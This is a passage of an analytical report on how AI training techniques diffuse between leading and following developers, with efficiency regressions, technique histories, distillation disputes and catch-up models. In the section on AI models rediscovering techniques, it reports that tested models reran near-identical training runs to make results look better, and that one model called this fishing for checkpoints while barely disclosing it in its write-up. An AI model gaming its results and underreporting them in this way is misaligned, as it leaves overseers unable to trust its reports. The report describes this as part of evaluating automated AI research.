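The effect for the last period, relative to the first, was 0.692, which gives a factor of 10^0.877, or 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much computation to get the same score as one in the last.

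The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so steady progress would mean a roughly 3.5-fold gain per year. But progress doesn't look steady. The effect for the middle period was 0.702, so all of the measured gain had occurred by then. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain over the whole window was only 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from none. Much of the 7.5-fold gain may therefore reflect changes among smaller developers.

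### How much the companies differ

The table converts each developer effect into a multiplier relative to small developers. The ranges are based on the published standard errors but leave out any uncertainty in 0.789, so they are too narrow.

| Developer | Compute multiplier | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
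| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most for diffusion lags. The data cannot rule out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were no more efficient than small developers. DeepSeek's estimate is surprisingly low for a company known for efficient training, but its range is also wide.

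The differences between developers also change with model size. Across all 809 models, Microsoft was more than 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. In a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, it was only 1.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's advantage seems to have been mainly in small models.

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect "secret sauce", but they include high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering skill in it as well as algorithms. Microsoft's Phi models are a likely example, since Epoch AI cites their gains from synthetic data (model-generated training text). A rival that learned how Microsoft trained Phi would still have to produce the data.

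The comparison group creates another problem. The leaderboard behind most of the data includes 770 models built on 211 base models, and the researchers assigned each adapted model the training text of its base. Many small developers presumably adapted a large company's open-weight model. In those cases, the multiplier measures only the advantage that remained after the small developer borrowed most of the large one's work.

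Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same company. After allowing for computation and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, a larger gap than the advantage of any company except Nvidia and Microsoft. Some of this variation comes from specialization, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general test. This variation also suggests that a company's methods do not guarantee a good result, even for the company itself.

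### Why computation dominates at the frontier

Across the full sample, computation explained 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers 14%, and differences between individual models 47%. The pattern was very different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the top models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, as computation grew about 5,000-fold.

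| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. Computation accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The study concludes from these figures that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

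OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training computation, so the study used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of computation falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. An overestimate could explain the large negative model effect, but GPT-4.5 may instead have been inefficient. The main finding held when the researchers removed all 16 models that relied on such estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and computation explained 1.5 points of its 1.8-point lead over Llama 2 70B.

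According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This supports the view that a shortage of chips causes part of the lag between open and closed models.

A rival with the same chips would not necessarily catch up. Very large training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or slow down drastically. Patel and Han suggest that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made such runs possible, not because they saved computation. The regression attributes the resulting performance to computation, although the company could not have used that much computation without the know-how.

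Methods matter more below the frontier. The smallest major-developer model to score at least 15% needed 10^23.1 training operations in early 2023 and 10^21.4 by the end of the window, a 50-fold reduction. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally. Nvidia made the later model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. The formula leaves out the larger model's training, so a follower without such a model could not have repeated the reduction.

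### What it would take to measure a lag

A developer effect measures a difference in efficiency, not the time needed to close it. The estimates imply that OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek might have closed that gap in a month or might never have closed it. Converting the gap into time with a yearly rate of progress gives very different answers depending on the rate. A gap of 4.6 times is about four and a half months of progress at MIRI's 60 times a year, and more than three years at Patel and Han's 1.57 times.

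The study also treats each developer's effect as constant over the whole window. Suppose a company has a secret technique that makes it ten times as efficient, and its rivals learn it halfway through. The regression would estimate a single average advantage and count some of the technique's spread as shared progress. It would not show when the rivals caught up, which is needed to measure the lag.

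With efficiency estimates for each company at each date, researchers could calculate a follower's backward-looking gap in efficiency. The current data are too sparse, covering 122 models from ten major developers over ten quarters, or about one model per developer per quarter. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 41-fold spread between models, researchers would need about 17 independent models from a company in a quarter to estimate its average efficiency to within a factor of two.

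The tests would also have to improve. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11 times instead of 7.5, and the spread within companies was 186 times instead of 41. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap in scores between rich and poor developers must eventually close on any test with a maximum score, even if the gap in computation keeps growing. In the Mertens equation, ten times as much computation raises a score of 50% by 19 points but a score of 95% by less than 3 points. Log-odds correct for this only if the curve has the right shape near the maximum score. The data also stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which the best-known developers have concentrated on since then.

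Even good efficiency curves would give only a matching lag. Measuring a knowledge lag requires a record of when each company first used each technique, how much computation the technique saved at several scales, and whether the company found it independently. The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, provides a small public version of such a record. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, using the same data and eight identical chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the speedrun's records, which document the design and training curve of every winning entry, to estimate an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Because contestants publish their methods, the speedrun can't show how long secret techniques take to spread. A comparable record for closed models would need dates from inside the companies,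 not just release dates.

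## Histories of individual machine-learning techniques

Without such records, outsiders have to date each technique from papers, product releases and press reports. A date of first private use counts here as documented if the originator or an official record gives it, and as inferred if outsiders worked it out. Inferred dates are more likely to be too late than too early, because a company can use a technique for months before anyone else notices.

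### Published methods that took time to copy

Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017, probably within months of getting it to work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that the team trained every model in the transformer paper on one machine with eight graphics chips. Many university groups could therefore have repeated the work. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year after Google published it. Because the method was already public, OpenAI presumably spent that year finding a new use for it.

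GPT-3 took far longer to spread. OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the model's design and main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the code, data or weights. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020 but did not reveal it until December 2021. Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, only in May 2022. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July.

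Learning the method took up little of this two-year lag. Meta's training log for OPT-175B covers about 11 weeks, so Meta seems to have started late rather than worked slowly. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, began its training code in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022. The group based its settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for its own at that scale. OpenAI's paper saved it some expensive experiments, but the group still had to write the code, build a dataset and find enough computers.

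Mixture-of-experts models took even longer to go from publication to wide use. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token, or piece of text, to only a few of them, so it can store more without needing much more computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its first major reasoning model.

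Google published the mixture-of-experts approach for language models in January 2017 and later released the weights of one such model, the Switch Transformer. Press reports in mid-2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If the reports were right, OpenAI was using the technique by August 2022, when it finished training GPT-4. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, the first widely used open model of this kind, in December 2023.

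Mixtral came 16 months after that inferred date but almost seven years after Google's paper, so secrecy explains little of the wait. The engineering was difficult. Experts are often spread across chips that have to exchange data constantly, and a badly balanced model overloads a few experts by sending them most of its text. DeepSeek was still publishing new ways to balance the load in 2024.

### From o1 to R1

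OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors those that earn a reward, but it did not publish the detailed method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later, and published the model's weights and a description of its training.

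DeepSeek's researchers started with an existing language model and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A simple program checks each final answer and gives a reward if it is right. A separate reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.
3. Each answer gets a score, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
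4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On a harder question, where only one of the 16 answers is right, that answer would score +3.87. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

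R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that this was comparable to the score of OpenAI's September version of o1. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand conversational examples and further rounds of training.

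The lag depends on which version of o1 is used for comparison. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the o1 version of 17 December 2024, so by that measure DeepSeek was five weeks behind. Cloutier and colleagues used a broader set of tests and found that it took 8.5 months for an updated R1 to match o1-preview. The 4.3-month figure measures how long DeepSeek took to get the technique working and release the result.

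DeepSeek probably found its method largely by itself. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. Its researchers also recorded two approaches that failed early in R1's development: rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. A team working from a leaked recipe would have had less reason to try them. Still, everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the money. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since rivals try harder once they know something is possible.

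OpenAI may have used a different method, in which case R1 matched o1's capability without showing followers how OpenAI had achieved it. OpenAI had a working version before it released o1 in September 2024. Press reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of o1, the lag from first private use to R1 was about 14 months.

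Release dates can even put the followers in the wrong order. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the technique behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, a month after R1. If the rumor is true, Anthropic was months ahead of DeepSeek in know-how, though its later release made it look slower.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a similar case with better records. DeepMind used it in a competition in mid-2020 and announced its success that November. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design then built RoseTTAFold in about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021, so the academics had achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy before they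 could read DeepMind's paper on the method.

### Techniques that leaders can take from followers

Know-how also spreads from followers to leaders. Alibaba used GRPO in its own mathematics models by September 2024, seven months after DeepSeek published it. In May 2024 DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by compressing the record a language model keeps of every earlier token in a conversation, which can become very large. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

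OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have adopted both techniques as soon as they read the papers. They seldom reveal which published methods their models use, so outsiders can't measure how long these companies take to adopt them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, thinks R1 may have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning on language models in the first eight months of 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because the richer companies can copy too.

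### The dates together

The lags in this table run from the leader's paper or product announcement to the outside use named in the fourth column. They would be longer if counted from first private use.

| Technique | First private use | Method public | Notable outside use | Lag | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google) | Early 2017, inferred | June 2017 | June 2018, OpenAI's GPT | 12 months | Publication |
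| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | By May 2020, documented | May 2020, except code and data | December 2020, Gopher; May 2022, OPT-175B | 7 months; 23 months | Publication |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Mid-2020, documented | July 2021 | Mid-2021, RoseTTAFold | About 7 months | Inference from an outline |
| Mixture of experts in GPT-4 (OpenAI) | By August 2022, inferred | 2017, general method | December 2023, Mixtral | 9 months | Publication |
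| Reasoning by reinforcement learning (OpenAI) | Late 2023, inferred | January 2025, DeepSeek's version | January 2025, R1 | 4.3 months | Independent rediscovery after a hint |
| GRPO (DeepSeek) | Early 2024, inferred | February 2024 | September 2024, Alibaba | 7 months | Publication |
| MLA (DeepSeek) | Spring 2024, inferred | May 2024 | July 2025, Kimi K2 | 14 months at most | Publication |

Reasoning models had the shortest lag, even though their originator published the least. One reason is that they promised a large gain, so many laboratories started on them at once. DeepSeek also had a strong base model and a suitable algorithm ready. Mixtral and OPT-175B show that publication doesn't guarantee quick use.

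Like the table of cryptographic discoveries, this table leaves out anything still secret. Every case in it involved a famous model or a published paper. A better way to filter training text might be as valuable as GRPO, but it has no launch date and leaves little trace in the product.

Barnett's larger collection also omits, as he notes, techniques that closed laboratories developed and kept secret. It covers 36 techniques used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible with eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips, which suggests that followers with modest resources can invent useful methods. The secret techniques may have needed far more chips, since closed laboratories often work at the largest scales.

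### How distillation copies a capability

A follower can get some of a technique's benefits through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, without learning the technique itself. Those answers don't include the reward rules and practice problems used to train the stronger model, or its developer's failed experiments.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples selected with R1, without putting them through R1's reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these models did better than the small ones DeepSeek tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. A company with little computing power may therefore prefer distillation even if it knows the original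 method.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make training several times as efficient. It doubts that distillation can fully replace reinforcement learning, because models seem to need their own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also keep its best model private so that followers cannot distill it.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Soon after R1 came out, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. When DeepSeek submitted its paper to the journal *Nature*, its researchers denied this, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained many answers generated by those models, but said they had not included such text on purpose.

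That accidental exposure to web text written by OpenAI's models may have helped DeepSeek's base model produce right answers more often, although nobody has measured by how much. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward a right answer if the model sometimes produces one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that training can turn a right answer among a model's 15 likeliest guesses into its first choice.

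DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders can't fully check its denial. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure of the denial either, but he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning, which would have made that reasoning hard to copy.

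In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic made the broader accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. DeepSeek's earlier denial doesn't cover this accusation, because it concerned R1 and OpenAI's models.

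Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) therefore asked where the line lies between such copying and standard industry practice. The dispute is more about permission and false accounts than about the technique.

The alleged amount of data is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI also describes a test, based on the words and phrases different models overuse, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give the results. Models could also overuse the same words and phrases because they were trained on the same web pages.

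### Publication policies

OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. DeepSeek followed o1 in less time than that, so such an embargo may do little to slow a follower already working on the same problem, though it could do more to slow one that depends on published papers.

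Companies have also changed their policies on releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved toward openness with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. A policy change at one or two companies could therefore lengthen or shorten the public's lag by months without any change in what researchers know.

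### Trade-secret cases

Court cases show that some people take AI secrets with them, but none has yet provided a lag to measure. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while he had ties to Chinese technology companies. The pages were about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them together as a supercomputer. No known model or machine resulted from the theft, so there is no end date from which to calculate a lag.

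Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source code and information about running data centers. OpenAI denied the allegation. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not shown misconduct by OpenAI itself, as opposed to its new employees, but allowed xAI to amend it. The executive's e-mail gave TSMC more direct evidence against SMIC.

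Hiring may be one of the fastest ways for techniques to spread. Researchers move often between AI companies, and California law makes it very hard for employers to stop them from joining a competitor. An engineer who remembers that an idea failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files. Hiring is not the documented route in any of the histories in the table, but that is probably more because the records are incomplete than because it is rare.

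### Can AI models rediscover techniques?

If AI models could invent training methods by themselves, a follower might need neither a leak nor many researchers. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's first test of this. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. To succeed, a model had to match the performance of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but it could use a different method to do so. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

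GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have come from earlier work that the model could access. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

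Newer models did better but still fell short, although they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. These models already had the idea but struggled to make it work. EleutherAI also spent most of its time on GPT-NeoX-20B on implementation.

Owen and Bye tested only one technique and did not give human researchers the same task and budget. Most human teams might also fail to invent something as good as SDPO in 3,000 chip-hours. But a separate experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect had a similar result. Its agents, also working without the internet, produced no fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked best resembled published ones.

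AI models have done much better in cryptography than in machine learning, because a cryptographic result like the attack on HAWK is easy to check. Testing a new training method requires long, noisy experiments, and a chance result can be mistaken for a real improvement. AI is therefore likely to shorten the lag first for techniques that are easy to test. Owen and Bye expect the lag to shorten for other techniques too, since recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

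## Models that turn a lag into a lead

Forecasters often start from a lag because they can estimate it without knowing the leader's secrets. They need a model to turn the lag into something more useful, such as how much extra computing power the secrets are worth, or how long the leader could stop work before a follower caught up.

### From months of secrecy to an efficiency edge

Suppose a leader's private methods make its training g times as efficient each year, and a method stays private for an average of L years. The leader's edge over a follower that has only the public methods is

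edge = g^L

With g = 3, an average lag of four months gives the leader an edge of 3^(1/3), or a factor of 1.44, and an average lag of one year gives a factor of 3. With the four-month lag, the follower needs 44% more computation than the leader to train an equally good model.

The formula is equivalent to counting the methods that only the leader has. If the leader finds one method a month, each must make training about 9.6% more efficient for efficiency to triple in a year, since 1.096^12 is about 3. If every method spreads after four months, the leader always has four that nobody else has, which make its training 1.096^4, or about 1.44, times as efficient as its followers'.

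The average lag has to be the mean, not the median. If 90% of methods spread in four months and 10% take five years, the median is four months, which would give an edge of 1.44 times. But the mean is 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 × 5, or 0.8 years, so the true edge is 3^0.8, or 2.4 times. At any time the leader holds 3.6 methods that spread quickly and 6 that spread slowly, so the slow tenth of its discoveries makes up over 60% of its secrets. Outsiders are least likely to hear about the slow methods, so a mean based on known cases will probably be too low.

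The edge also depends heavily on g.

| Yearly gain from private methods (g) | Mean of 4 months | Mean of 0.8 years | Mean of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 50 times | 3.7 | 23 | 50 |

Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 covers all software progress, only part of which comes from methods that start out private. If software improves tenfold a year and half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is public from the start, g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

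### Where the conversion goes wrong

The formula assumes that all gains are the same size, but in practice they vary a lot. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that leading AI companies often find methods that save a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. One tenfold gain equals about 13 of the small ones compounded, so L should be a mean weighted by the size of each gain. If the slow tenth of methods in the example supplies 20% of the total gain, the weighted mean is 1.27 years and the edge is 4.0. If it supplies only 5%, the edge is 1.9. The second case may be more realistic, because a large gain attracts more rivals, as in the rush to build reasoning models.

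The formula also assumes that a method stays useful for as long as it stays secret. If every method becomes obsolete after two years, one kept secret for five years helps the leader for only two. The mean useful life is then 0.5 years, and the edge falls from 2.4 to 1.7. A young company also has a smaller edge, since it can't yet hold any five-year-old secrets. The follower may have private methods of its own, and if those are worth a factor of 1.5, an edge of 2.4 shrinks to 1.6.

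A secret method's advantage may depend on the scale of training, so a single number may not describe it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that cuts compute by a factor of 2 in a training run of 10^15 operations but by a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10^25. Two leaders who train at different scales could keep this method secret for equally long and get very different leads from it.

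Amodei used a similar calculation in January 2025 to argue that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was unsurprising. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 9 and 12 months earlier. He guessed that cost efficiency improved fourfold each year, which would have made equal performance 2.8 to 4 times cheaper by then. He allowed another factor of two because he thought DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than Sonnet, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek reported spending $6 million, while Amodei put Sonnet's cost at a few tens of millions and concluded that DeepSeek's cost was at best in line with the trend.

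Amodei runs a competitor and was defending export controls, and he didn't give Sonnet's exact cost. But the calculation shows how a follower can produce a cheaper model without having overtaken the leader. The leader's methods had presumably improved during the same months, so the difference in cost between a new model and an old one mostly reflects the time that passed between them.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

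Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a country would have if it paused AI development and a rival carried on. The follower in this model advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, d, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the catch-up time follows in four steps:

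1. Let y be the gap t months after the halt. The follower moves at a speed of a + dy while the leader stands still, so y shrinks at that speed.
2. This speed equals d × (y + a/d), so the quantity y + a/d shrinks by a constant proportion each month: y + a/d = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt).
3. The follower has caught up at time T, when y = 0. Setting y to zero and rearranging gives e^(dT) = 1 + dG/a.
4. Writing u for dG/a, the catch-up time is T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d.

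The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, diffusion is supplying 80% of the follower's total progress.

Forecasters usually know the raw lead, which is the backward-looking gap in months, better than they know G. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at a speed of a + dG, so the raw lead was G ÷ (a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this gives

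catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With no diffusion, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The ratio rises as the follower relies more on diffusion, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. The table shows a case with a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. One unit is the progress both sides made in a month before the halt.

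| Months since the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year and the rest in the second half. By the end of the year, it is moving at a fifth of its initial speed.

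### What the estimated US lead implies

The figures of six and twelve months come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the raw US lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to China's use of algorithms discovered in America and its distillation of American models. For the same reason, it predicts that a slowdown by US companies would slow China as well.

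Gan infers from these estimates how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The last column below follows from the same equations.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's speed without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 6% of its old speed |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 42% |

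These shares come from the model, not from measurement, as Gan also says. The model calculates them from two judgments, and a small change in either one changes the shares a lot. With a raw lead of six months, diffusion supplies 58% of China's progress if China would need nine months to catch up instead of twelve, and 94% if it would need eighteen.

The figures also include what China gains from distillation, so they are not shares of know-how alone. The raw lead depends on other things too, such as how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* earlier estimated that China would be only three to six months behind in a scenario where America had five times the computing power, because China would pool its chips in one project while American chips stayed scattered among many companies.

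The model also uses an unrealistically simple rule for diffusion. If a fixed share of the gap closes each month, every piece of missing know-how is equally likely to spread next month, however long it has stayed secret. In the six-month case, d is 13.3% a month, which implies a mean lag of 7.5 months. Only about one secret in 3,000 would last five years, compared with one in ten in the earlier example. If the real distribution of lags has a longer tail, the follower will take longer to close the last part of the gap than the model predicts, unless it finds other methods that work as well.

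### Slowing down, secrecy and chips

In this model, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the six-month case is a fifth of the leader's old speed. If the leader drops to half its old speed, the gap shrinks from 6 units towards 2.2 and then holds steady. The smaller gap reduces the leader's safety margin, because the follower could catch up in 6.8 months instead of 12 if the leader then halted.

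The model can also be used to compare tighter secrecy, which lowers d, with chip restrictions, which lower a. For small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds 10% of the raw lead to the catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds 10% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a catch-up time of twelve months and a raw lead of six, each adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead is four months instead, secrecy adds 0.8 months and chip restrictions add 0.4. If the raw lead is eight months, secrecy adds 0.4 and chip restrictions add 0.8. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore too wide to show which policy would add more time, even before considering their drawbacks.

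In Gan's full version, research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve. The follower's initial reliance on diffusion is 81%, close to the simple version's result. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

A lag is a poor guide to the time available, because growing computing power lets a follower close the same gap faster. If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the capacity for research every year. A follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would catch up in 12 months. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

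Two followers with the same lag can also pose different threats. Gan keeps the lag at six months and increases the follower's own research capacity. When diffusion's share of the follower's progress falls from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6.

### Leaders that stay ahead without secrets

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the opposite assumption, that everyone gets each efficiency gain at once. Developers differ only in how much they spend. A model's performance, p, depends on the investment, i, through two functions:

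p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Small developers can therefore reach capabilities that only the largest once had, while the largest use the same gains to move further ahead.

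In this model, followers lag even if the leader keeps no secrets. If the leader spends R times as much as a follower, both budgets stay constant and efficiency is multiplied by g each year, the follower reaches the leader's current level after ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years. With R = 10 and g = 3, that takes 2.1 years. The follower never catches up while the leader keeps advancing. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in computing power is still tenfold after both sides adopt the same improvement.

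Private methods add to this lag. If the leader's secrets last 0.8 years on average, its advantage is 10 × 2.4, or 24 times, and the follower's lag is ln(24) ÷ ln(3), or 2.9 years. The extra 0.8 years equals L. Under these assumptions, each extra month of secrecy adds a month to the follower's lag, but most of the lag comes from the difference in budgets and would remain if the leader published everything.

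Pilz and colleagues recognize that equal access to efficiency gains is unrealistic, since leading companies now publish so little that these gains spread mainly when employees change companies. Unequal access strengthens their conclusion that the largest investors will reach new capabilities first, as long as those investors also have the best private methods. If a smaller company has the best methods, it can get there first. For example, a company with a third of the leader's computing power would be ahead if its methods were four times as efficient.

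Pilz and colleagues' conclusion that capabilities spread to smaller developers is weaker if followers get fewer new algorithms. A follower that got none would have to wait for cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, so making up a tenfold difference in budgets would take about 6.6 years. That is an extreme case, because followers also do their own research, and a leader can give them its capabilities at once by releasing a model's weights.

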